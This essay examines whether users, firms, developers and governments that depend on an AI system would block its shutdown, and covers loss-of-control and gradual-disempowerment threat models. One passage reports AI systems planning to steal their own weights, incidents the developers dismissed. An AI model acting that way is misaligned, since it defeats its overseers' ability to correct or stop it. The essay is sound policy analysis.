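# Whether people and institutions that depend on an AI system would stop it from being turned off

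## What turning off an AI system means and who would object

Suppose an official at a national regulator has good evidence that an AI system is dangerous. Hospitals use the system to sort incoming patients, banks use it to check payments for fraud, and several million people use it every day for work, study or company. The official has the legal power to order it shut down, and the developer could comply within hours. But shutting it down tonight would leave emergency departments short-handed tomorrow morning, and hospital directors, bank executives and legislators would all warn the official about this. The question is whether the people and institutions that depend on such a system, or profit from it, would prevent the official from turning it off.

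*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, describes in general terms how an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to the machines, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable. A fallback, meaning a tested way of doing the work without the AI system, makes an interruption less disruptive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) addresses whether an AI system might itself resist being turned off, which is a separate question from the human resistance discussed here.

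### Four kinds of shutdown

"Turning off" an AI system can mean at least four things, and it matters a good deal which one somebody is objecting to.

A *retirement* is a developer's own decision to stop offering a model. Developers usually do this for commercial reasons, since old models cost money to run and they have newer ones to sell. One example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a chat model with an unusually devoted following.

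A *withdrawal* is narrower because an organisation removes a system only from its own work, and the system keeps running elsewhere. The US Defense Department did this with Anthropic's Claude. Whoever runs the organisation, such as a hospital board or a minister, makes the decision.

A *suspension* is a stop that a government orders, whether temporary or permanent. Few governments have a clear power to do this. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the Act, "withdraw" means taking a model off the market, which counts as a suspension here. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to formal powers if those fail, according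 to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing published by WSGR Data Advisor.

The law has more gaps elsewhere. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, though the recipient may refuse for good cause. Vietnam's agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. The United States has no federal statute on stopping AI systems. In June 2026, its government used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

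The last kind of shutdown, a *general halt*, means turning off all AI systems of a given type at once, so that no close substitute remains. Only governments could order one, and probably only several of them together, because users could otherwise move to a foreign system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need the capacity for an emergency shutdown. The paper describes this as technically fairly straightforward if the systems run only in data centres. Copies scattered across consumer hardware would be much harder to find.

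A general halt differs from a pause in development, which would stop companies from building more capable models but leave the present ones running. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends such a pause where possible because it reduces the material losses and political difficulty of restraint. A developer and its shareholders might lose a lot from a pause, but a hospital would lose nothing immediately.

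There is some evidence on who does the stopping in practice. Perez took incidents from a public database of reported AI harms, had two language models code each one independently, and settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, 972 involved no stop at all. The other 241 break down like this:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
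| A private decision, such as a developer taking a product down | 76 |
| An order from an agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In the 972 incidents without a stop, usually nobody had the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system. In 340 of them, though, a stop was available and nobody used it. Those are the cases in which defenders could have mattered, but we cannot tell from the figures how often people left the system running because they depended on it rather than through inattention. The database also includes only reported incidents, and most of them involve systems far less embedded than the one in the opening scene.

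### Who would object

A *constituency* is a group that shares a stake in a decision and acts politically to protect it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) outlines where the constituencies for a running AI system might come from. It uses a safety engineering method for examining, part by part, how control over a system could fail. One such failure occurs when a controller knows that a system should go offline but won't act because of economic, operational, political or psychological dependence on it. The paper describes possibilities and does not count real cases, but these four kinds of dependence help in going through the likely defenders.

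Users are the largest group affected. Most would lose a convenience that a rival product would largely replace. A few have grown attached to one model's manner, and for them a rival may be no substitute at all.

Business customers would lose income while the system was down, and would then pay a *switching cost*, the one-time expense of moving to something else, which includes rebuilding software, retraining staff and certifying the new system. Hospitals would face the same losses, but patients would bear part of them.

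The developer would lose sales and reputation, and its staff might lose their jobs, the value of their shares and the product of years of work. Not all staff would defend the system, though. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly called for an international capacity to slow the automated development of AI. Investors, who would lose money, have less reason to be divided. If the developer were large enough, they could also argue that its collapse would hurt everyone else. This argument has led governments to rescue banks they considered too big to fail, meaning so large that their failure would do intolerable damage.

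Government agencies are an awkward case because an agency can be both a customer of the system and part of the government that decides whether to turn it off. A defence ministry or tax authority might lose a capability it no longer maintains in any other form. The psychological dependence that Barrett and colleagues describe also applies here, since officials who have staked budgets and reputations on an AI project have a motive not to see what is wrong with it.

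Finally, some people think an AI system has moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. They would object on its behalf even if they didn't use the system or own any part of it. A refund or a better model from a competitor would not answer their objection.

### Why small groups with large stakes organise

A group with a stake in a decision may not fight over it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives the standard explanation of why some groups do and others do not. When a group wins a tariff or blocks a law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. A member who pays for the campaign bears the full expense but receives only a fraction of the gain. In a large group, that fraction is so small that a self-interested member does not contribute, even if everyone agrees on the goal. In a small group, one member's share may be big enough to justify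 the effort.

Suppose a government proposes to suspend an AI system. The suspension would cost 1,000 firms $5 million each, or $5 billion in total. It would also reduce a danger to 300 million people, a benefit worth $20 to each of them, or $6 billion in total. The country would gain $1 billion overall, but each firm would have 250,000 times as much at stake as each citizen.

In this example, a lobbying campaign costs $2 million and, for simplicity, is certain to decide the matter for whichever side pays for it. Olson's condition for one member to pay alone is F > C/V, where C is the cost, V is the gain to the whole group, and F is the fraction of that gain that goes to the member. For a firm, F is 1/1,000 and C/V is 1/2,500, so a single firm would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign. For a citizen, F is 1/300,000,000 and C/V is 1/3,000, so the citizen's share is 100,000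 times too small to meet the condition. Political scientists call this situation *concentrated losses and diffuse benefits*, in which a few lose much from a decision, many gain a little each, and the few organise more readily.

Real campaigns can fail. If this one raised the firms' chance of winning by ten percentage points, it would be worth $500,000 to each, and five of them would have to share the cost while the other 995 paid nothing. Olson expected even small groups to spend less than would be best for the group, and their largest members to pay a disproportionate share. The National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, got about half its money from about 5% of its members. A group of 1,000 is not small by the standards of Olson's book, which reports that 153 of 421 trade associations in the American metal-products industry had fewer than 20 members. The few companies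 that build the most capable AI systems are closer to that size.

Three limits of the theory bear directly on shutdown, and Olson himself identified the first. Single industries win tax loopholes and favourable tariffs because no other group organises against them, but he observed that business as a whole had failed to stop the growth of welfare legislation and progressive taxation. On a question that divides the entire nation, a small lobby faces other organised groups. A dispute over one company's model might well resemble a tariff fight, but a general halt would be a national question.

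Sociologists have also disputed the claim about size. Oliver and Marwell, in *Paradox of Group Size*, point out that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. The example above assumes that every citizen values the reduced danger at exactly $20, but in a real population of 300 million, some people would value it thousands of times more, and enough of them could mount a campaign without everyone else.

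In a footnote, Olson concedes that his theory is not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic groups, or for groups held together by personal ties. The theory would lead us to expect that millions of chatbot users with a few dollars each at stake will never organise, but it was not built to explain users who feel that they are losing a companion, or people who object for the AI's sake.

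### How a service can create its own defenders

Olson mostly takes a group's stake as given and asks whether the group will act on it. Research on *policy feedback* examines how such stakes arise, and its central finding is that a government programme can create the groups that later defend it.

The best-known case comes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's history of American social policy, *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers*. After the Civil War, Congress made pensions for Union veterans more generous, and veterans then organised to demand still better ones. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the political scientist Paul Pierson drew together this and similar studies and distinguished the ways the effect works.

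A programme gives people something to defend and sometimes the means to defend it. A gap in a programme can do the same. American health benefits for the elderly were inadequate, which left room for AARP, an association of older Americans, to sell its members insurance. People joined for the insurance, and the association became a lobby with no equal in other countries. This fits Olson's solution to the problem of organising large groups, which is to offer members a private benefit that outsiders do not get. An AI developer that already has an account, a subscription and a message channel for every user would have much of what it needs to organise them.

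Pierson calls another mechanism *lock-in*. People respond to a policy by making commitments that are hard to reverse, such as learning a skill or buying a house in a suburb that only a motorway makes habitable. Lock-in is likely where set-up costs are high, where people get better at using a thing with practice, where its value depends on others using it too, and where everyone expects it to last. In the American public pension system, for example, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so a switch to private saving would force one generation to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. Pierson thinks this partly explains why Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system. Margaret Thatcher could move Britain towards private pensions because the British earnings-related scheme had not yet matured.

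All four conditions plausibly hold for an AI system built into a hospital's records or a bank's payment checks. But an AI service is usually a private product, so extending the argument from pensions to software relies on analogy. The political scientist Jacob Hacker's work on employer health insurance and pensions in the United States makes the analogy more reasonable, because those private benefits also shaped later politics. Pierson wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how often feedback occurs, because researchers had collected persuasive examples without designing studies that could measure frequency. A programme can also damage its own cause, as when the patronage around Civil War pensions weakened support for a wider old-age pension.

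Pierson observes that lock-in often produces no conflict, because people stop discussing the alternative. The strongest dependence may therefore not show up in public fights over shutdown. Perez describes a similar case in COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but no court or agency halted it. Perez attributes this to the lack of any institution responsible for reviewing the program, which may fully explain it.

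### What a substitute changes

How hard a customer fights a shutdown should depend on what they would lose, which is rarely the full value of the service. *Dependence* here means the loss a user would suffer if a system stopped and they switched to the best available substitute.

In a second invented example, a company uses an AI service that is worth $100 million a year to it. The best rival service is worth $90 million a year, and switching to it costs a one-time $15 million. If a government suspends the first service, the company loses $25 million in the first year, made up of $10 million in lost value and the $15 million switching cost, and $10 million a year after that. The company has good reason to complain, but its first-year loss is a quarter of the $100 million that the service is worth to it each year.

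Now suppose that every similar system stops at the same time. The best substitute is manual work, worth $40 million a year. If the changeover again costs $15 million, the company loses $75 million in the first year and $60 million each year after that. The first-year loss has tripled because the rival system is no longer available, although the value of the original service hasn't changed.

The example makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the company switches immediately, but a month with nothing in place would lose it another $7.5 million of the rival's value. It also assumes that the rival can serve all its new customers at once, which is doubtful if the suspended system was the market leader. The $40 million for manual work assumes that the company still employs people who can do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that this knowledge may fade as organisations hand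 work over to AI.

If a general halt tripled the losses of the 1,000 firms in the earlier example, they would lose $15 billion, far more than the $6 billion that the public gained from the suspension. The firms would object quickly, and they would be right to object unless the halt gave each of the 300 million people protection from danger worth more than $50.

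## The view that dependence will make shutdown politically unworkable

Some writers on AI risk expect that by the time a government wants to turn off a dangerous AI system, too much will depend on it for a shutdown order to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats advanced AI as a national security problem, presents the bleakest version of this view.

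In their account, competition drives the dependence. A company that lets AI guide its decisions moves faster than one that waits for human managers, so the slower company has to follow or lose its customers. As more companies do this, each needs more AI to keep up. The systems start with emails and administrative work, and over time they come to supervise departments and run supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and write that "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". Armed forces also come to depend on AI, because a force without it would lose to one that had it. People give up control without ever deciding to, through steps that each save time or money and look sensible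 to the person taking them.

An expensive shutdown could still go ahead if enough people demanded it, but their demand might not count for much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that need would shrink, and so would the leverage of anyone who objected. The nearest existing case is the *rentier state*, which relies on oil or similar revenue and barely taxes its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everybody else. A government that relied on taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position, and it would destroy its own income if it ordered a general AI shutdown.

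In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a shutdown could fail because the people who wanted it had lost their influence, even if no constituency defended the AI system.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes a more measured position in *The Closing Window*. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and grades each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. Barnett grades society's dependence on AI, together with public support for it, as difficult to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. Barnett also marks these two as making each other worse, so a dependent public strengthens the companies, which in turn strengthen public support. Five technical developments, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, are graded almost impossible to reverse. On this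 grading, a government could still overcome dependence, though with difficulty.

The grades are Barnett's judgement and are not based on measurements. They concern a halt to further development, which should be easier than turning off systems already in use.

The argument that runs through these works has five premises:

1. Wide use of AI systems turns into dependence on them.
2. Dependence means that some groups would lose a great deal in a shutdown.
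3. Those groups organise to prevent it.
4. The people with the power to order the shutdown give in.
5. They give in even when they have evidence that the system is dangerous.

All five claims have to be true for the conclusion to follow. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The case for this view includes a long argument that use turns into dependence, but much less about why officials would give in.

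### From use to dependence

Gallup regularly polls American employees on how often they use AI at work. In August 2026, 53% said they used it at least a few times a year, and only 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's running summary of the results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) reported the February figures, and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) covered the second-quarter figures.

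| 2026 survey | Use AI at least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily | Say their employer has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Second quarter | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| August | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

These figures measure use, not dependence. Someone can use a tool every day and lose very little if it stops working. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes two workers who show the difference. Joyce Hatzidakis, a high school art teacher in California, started using ChatGPT to polish her messages to parents, then switched to Google's Gemini when her school district adopted it. Gene Walinski, who works at a Home Depot in Florida, asks an AI assistant on his phone about electrical supplies roughly once an hour and thinks his job would suffer without it. But if a government suspended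 the model behind his assistant, he could presumably put the same questions to another one, and he would have to work without this help only if there were a general halt.

Other survey results also suggest that most workplace use of AI is still shallow. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. An employer who lost those time savings would work more slowly and probably be annoyed, but could keep operating.

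The surveys could miss the deepest dependence, though, because they rely on employees to report what they use. A nurse might truthfully answer that she never uses AI while a program decides which patients she sees first. That program may be the hardest one for the hospital to do without, even if nobody there thinks of it as a tool they use.

Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on the claim that people lose skills they no longer practise. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) explores this with a mathematical model in which people recover a skill faster the more of it they still have. Suppose that in each year without AI, a hospital's staff can regain half as much skill as they had at its start. Staff who had kept 40% of their original skill at sorting patients would be back to 60% after one year, while staff who had kept 1% would need about ten. In the model, a society that had delegated a skill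 completely would never recover it.

The paper derives this irreversibility mathematically, but the result depends on the model's assumption that learning is proportional to existing skill. A real hospital could hire retired nurses, or send its staff to train somewhere that still did the work by hand.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way for the skills to disappear even earlier. If people expect AI to take over a job, employers stop training for it and students stop choosing it, perhaps years before any AI system can do the work. An occupation could then be running out of people even while it makes little use of AI. This seems plausible, particularly for medical training, where a shortage takes years to fix, but Kulveit and colleagues present it as a prediction and offer no data on how far it has gone.

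### Who would lose, and how much

Daily use of AI at work varies widely by industry. In Gallup's August figures, it was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the seven other industries. Employees who use AI are also more likely to hold good jobs already, according to *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026). If these patterns last, a shutdown would fall hardest on wealthy industries and on employees who are used to being heard.

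Comparing AI to a power grid overstates the losses from suspending a single model, because a company that buys AI services can usually choose between several developers, while a city has only one grid. Hendrycks and colleagues write about disentangling society from AI altogether, which would take a general halt, and their argument is much stronger for that case. Even parts of a grid can be shut down, since operators deliberately cut power to whole districts when the alternative is a wider collapse.

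Substitutes don't protect the developer, however. The more easily customers can move to a rival, the more likely a suspended developer is to lose them for good. Competition would therefore reduce losses for hospitals and banks but increase them for the developer and its shareholders. Investors can have a lot at stake even without a suspension. Barnett observes in *The Closing Window* that the present wave of data centre construction is based on the assumption that AI will keep getting more capable.

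The claim that some groups would lose a great deal is well supported for developers and investors in any shutdown. For customers, it is true mainly in a general halt, or where one system is built so deeply into their work that switching would take months.

### Whether the losers would organise

Olson's theory predicts that a few companies with large stakes will organise easily, and there is already evidence that AI companies do. Barnett points to their lobbying against current attempts at regulation and expects them to lobby against any serious restraint. They do this partly because they tend to choose leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it. The companies could also use their own models to influence public opinion. Barnett mentions one documented case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked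 its critics.

Kulveit and colleagues add the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. They also note that some people are trying to reduce the stigma against intimate relationships with AI systems, an early sign that users can act politically too. The works offer little other evidence about users and business customers, and mostly assume that people who would lose from a shutdown will resist it.

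They also say little about people who would be glad to see a system shut down. The main exception is a caveat in *The Closing Window* that job losses and the misuse of AI might offset public support. The philosopher Petr Jedlička gives opposition much more weight in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička mainly objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, for instance, economic power buys political influence, which brings more economic power, and society slides towards catastrophe without any meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible given how people have responded to past technologies. Movements form, other movements form against them, and the path of a technology can change or reverse.

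This criticism has some force when applied to shutdown. As a bank replaces more of its payments staff with an AI system, it depends more on the system, but it also creates more former employees who are hostile to it. Jedlička doesn't estimate which side would prevail, but two of the social mechanisms in the paper, lock-in and emotional attachment, would help those who want to keep the system on.

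Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a strike by workers whom nobody needs does the employer no harm, so the former payments staff could be angry and organised and still have no power. They would keep their votes, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less as governments come to rely on AI for revenue and administration. Citizens still supply most of the labour and much of the tax today, so their support would matter to a government that wanted to suspend a system. It would matter far less several decades into the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

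### The OpenAI board's reversal in November 2023

Decision-makers may not give in even to strong opposition. Barnett predicts only that governments may face popular opposition to restraint, not that they will give in to it. The best-known case of people in charge giving in concerned a chief executive and did not involve a shutdown.

A nonprofit's board had ultimate control of OpenAI, mainly through its power to replace the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman had his job back within five days. In *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman treats this as a preview of what would happen if someone tried to turn off a dangerous AI system. He compares the firing to pressing an emergency button, which other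 people then forced the board to release.

The essay gives two reasons, the first of which is money. Senior employees were about to receive several million dollars each from a share sale that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would have collapsed without Altman. Newman expects a shutdown to have the same concentrated losses and diffuse benefits.

The board also acted too hastily. Three members had come to believe they could not govern Altman, but they needed a fourth vote. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed to provide it, they worried that he would change his mind, so they moved quickly and in secret. They did not line up the support of key people or offer a convincing explanation. Newman expects that with a dangerous AI system, those responsible will likewise put off an unpopular decision for as long as they can and then make it badly under pressure.

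A reader's comment below the essay gives the opposite interpretation. The reader thinks the board had support at first from people who assumed that Altman must have done something bad, and lost it when it became clear that there was no real reason for the dismissal. If so, an AI shutdown can work, but whoever orders it needs to be able to explain why.

This is a good reply, and the essay partly concedes it by listing the missing explanation among the board's failures. It also quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who concluded from interviews with both sides that the dispute was about control of the company and had nothing to do with safety. The board therefore had no danger to point to. But the share sale gave employees a motive to fight the dismissal whatever the board said. Because the board had both powerful opponents and a weak public case, we cannot tell from this episode which of the two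 defeated it.

The comparison with a government-ordered shutdown is also weak because OpenAI's employees could take much of the company's value with them to Microsoft, and the board couldn't stop them. A regulator that suspends a model doesn't need the developer's staff to stay. It can enforce the order with fines and courts, and keep it in place while the staff protest. The episode does show that a body with full formal authority can reverse itself within days when it meets organised resistance it hasn't prepared for. A government agency with little public support and a poorly explained order might do the same.

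Officials can also give in gradually. Barrett and colleagues describe how officials may impose a safety measure and then relax it because no accident has occurred, taking what could be luck as proof that the measure was unnecessary. A suspension would be especially vulnerable to this because each month without an accident would make the danger look smaller, even if the suspension was what prevented one. The affected companies would also have another month of losses to complain about.

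### Giving in despite evidence of danger

An official who backs down from shutting off a harmless system does little damage. The view is alarming only if officials would also back down when they had good evidence that the system was dangerous.

The Second Thoughts essay supports this with disasters unrelated to AI. NASA's leaders launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' explicit warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor, Ray Nagin, resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived, too late for more than 70,000 people to leave. Newman argues that the reasons for carrying on are familiar to everyone involved, while the reason for stopping is new, confusing and easy to discount. Stopping in time also leaves no proof that it was necessary. If NASA had postponed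 the launch, there would have been no explosion to show that the engineers were right.

These cases are better evidence of delay than of refusal. Nagin did eventually order the evacuation. If an AI system could do great harm within hours, a delay might be just as bad as a refusal, but if it was slowly corrupting financial records, a late shutdown would still do a lot of good. The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember Challenger, where the warnings went unheeded, and forget the launches that NASA postponed for good reasons.

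The essay even contains a quick shutdown. Microsoft turned off its chatbot Tay in 2016, just 16 hours after release, because Twitter users had taught it to produce offensive messages. Nobody's work relied on Tay, so the case fits the idea that dependence is what makes people hesitate, though a single case can't carry much weight. (A week later, Microsoft accidentally turned it back on.)

*Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue, and uses AI developers as evidence. Developers have repeatedly observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy. According to the book's resources, the companies found a reason to dismiss each incident and kept the models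 online, saying, for example, that the system was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too artificial to mean anything.

This is more relevant to the argument than the NASA examples, because it involves companies that had warning signs about their own AI products. But the companies' excuses may have been correct. A model that makes a hopeless plan in an artificial test may pose no danger, and a company with no financial interest could have reached the same conclusion. The companies' revenue is a reason to distrust their judgement, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

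Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry between states to be an even stronger reason to ignore danger. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might let AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement, even at a 10% or greater risk of losing control, if the alternative was to fall behind. A defence ministry would face a similar choice if it had to turn off a system while its rival kept one running. But this is a prediction, and the historical decision they describe in most detail was far more cautious. When physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead only because calculations put the risk below that.

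How much evidence an official *should* require depends on the cost of the shutdown. Suppose that a dangerous system might cause $1 trillion of damage. In the earlier example, suspending one system cost its business customers $5 billion, so the suspension would be worth ordering if the probability of the disaster it prevented were above 0.5%. A general halt that cost $15 billion would require a probability above 1.5%. Dependence on AI has tripled the risk needed to justify a shutdown, and an official who hesitates at 1% may be acting reasonably. At 10%, the expected damage is $100 billion, and the case for a halt is very strong even with every customer's losses counted in full.

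In practice, experts would disagree about the probability. One group might say 10% and another 0.1%, and at 0.1% the expected damage is only $1 billion, which would not justify even the cheaper suspension. Companies that wanted to keep the system running could fund and publicise the experts who said 0.1% to avoid having to defend a 10% risk of catastrophe. The official might then leave a dangerous system on, sincerely believing that the evidence was too weak to justify acting.

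## The view that defenders can be overruled

The opposing view is that an official who wants to turn off a dangerous AI system is in a stronger position than the preceding arguments suggest. Most users would accept another product, AI has organised opponents as well as defenders, and the companies and staff who might defend it disagree with each other.

The best-known case for thinking that people can stay in charge of AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people and institutions kept control. They write about control in general and say little about who would object to a shutdown, so an account of the politics has to draw on other sources.

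### Turning systems off before much depends on them

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so dangerous behaviour should appear while few people rely on the system.

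Narayanan and Kapoor's main real example is self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its competitor Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, which they think is a big part of why it fell behind, and it was due to close in 2025. Cruise's passengers could call a taxi instead, so they had little reason to fight for the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want engineers to build stopping mechanisms into AI systems, such as circuit breakers that halt operations automatically once some measure of danger passes a set level. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Circuit breakers partly address the worry that officials put off unpopular decisions, because officials can agree on the threshold in a calm period and nobody has to decide when the danger arises. Companies could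 still lobby to raise the threshold later, and a long stretch without accidents would help their case.

The essay predicts that AI will spread slowly through high-stakes work, which would give regulators time to act and let customers keep alternatives. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that society has many points of leverage when organisations deploy AI, and that controlling AI doesn't seem "particularly hard". But slow change could make shutdown harder. The guide mentions that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. An organisation that takes decades to install an AI system might need years to remove it.

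Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their optimism might be misplaced if one company became so powerful that its mistakes could bring down everyone else, or if AI were adopted faster than regulators could respond. They exclude military AI, so their argument doesn't cover the Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude. They also discuss social media, where regulators acted slowly, partly because researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms do. When a self-driving car hits someone, the cause is usually much clearer. Officials would probably find it easier to suspend an AI system that had clearly caused harm than one whose effects were disputed.

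### A rival product can split the coalition

Suppose the official suspends one developer's system but leaves competitors' systems running. A bank that uses the suspended system to check payments for fraud wants the checks to continue, and usually doesn't care which company provides them. Once the bank has moved to a competitor, it has little reason to spend money to get the old system back. The developer still wants its product restored, but it has lost the ally whose complaints would have worried the official most.

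Competitors also stand to gain from a suspension because they can sign up the customers that the suspended developer loses. Olson's theory therefore implies that they have a reason to stay out of the fight or even support the suspension. They might still help the developer if they feared that their own systems would be suspended next.

The company in the earlier example lost only a quarter of the service's annual value in its first year because it had a good substitute. The argument depends on switching remaining that easy, but switching may become harder. In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Akash Kapur, a fellow at the think tank New America, write that a company that sells only an AI model risks having to sell a commodity, something buyers can get just as well from anyone else. Developers can avoid this by also selling products built on the model, and Narayanan and Kapur think developers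 are already doing so aggressively. They warn that this will lock in customers and reduce competition. If a hospital bought its model, patient-record software and staff training from the same company, it would have to replace all three after a suspension.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, a popular AI service, over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to the concerns.

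The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) follows about 8,200 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how activity changed in each place. If activity had fallen by 3% in Italy and 1% in Austria and France, the researchers would attribute the extra two percentage points to the ban. This works only if activity would have changed by the same amount in all three countries without the ban.

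In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which uses a larger sample and adds Spain. In *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate team, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, compared Italy with France and Portugal over the whole four-week ban.

| Study | GitHub users | Time since the ban | Change in Italy compared with the other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
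| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | First two business days | Chance of publishing a software release fell by about 50% among users who listed an organisation |
| Same study | Same users | Next three business days | No significant change |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | First four business days | No significant change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Four weeks | Coding activity fell by 6.4% |

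The 50% figure refers to a rare event. A release is a finished version of a program that other people can install, and on a typical day only 2.4% of the users who listed an organisation published one. The ban reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points, or about 23 fewer releases over the two days among the roughly 960 Italians in this group. The study found no significant fall in its other measures of activity, and no effect on users who did not list an organisation.

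In the 2024 version, Italian users became about a third less likely on a given day to close an issue (a reported bug or request). But less experienced users became more productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't spot, though it may instead have distracted them.

Bonabi and colleagues think that a few days is too short to detect the full effect, because software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. Their estimate is the better guide to how much a month without ChatGPT reduced coding activity, because it covers a longer period and a larger sample. A 6.4% drop would hurt a software company, but the company could survive it.

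It is much less clear how the programmers recovered. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that the programmers probably lost time finding ways around the ban and then kept using ChatGPT. On the first working day of the ban, Italian Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by roughly a tenth over the week.

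Those figures cover the whole country, so they can't show whether the programmers who recovered were the ones evading the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many organisations prohibit such tools on their devices, and the fall in releases appeared only among users who listed an organisation. Some programmers may have switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't affect, or to the newly released chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues tested for evasion and switching and concluded that neither was likely to have changed their results much. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the recovery came from evasion.

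This episode offers evidence for both sides. A regulator cut off one of the world's most talked-about products almost overnight and kept it off for four weeks, until the company responded to its concerns, and the economic damage was small. But Italian programmers immediately complained that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, and some warned that the ban would make Italian businesses less competitive. If the programmers recovered by switching to other tools, this supports the idea that people will accept a substitute. If they recovered by evading the ban, it shows that users will undermine a shutdown they dislike, and a dangerous system would have remained in use.

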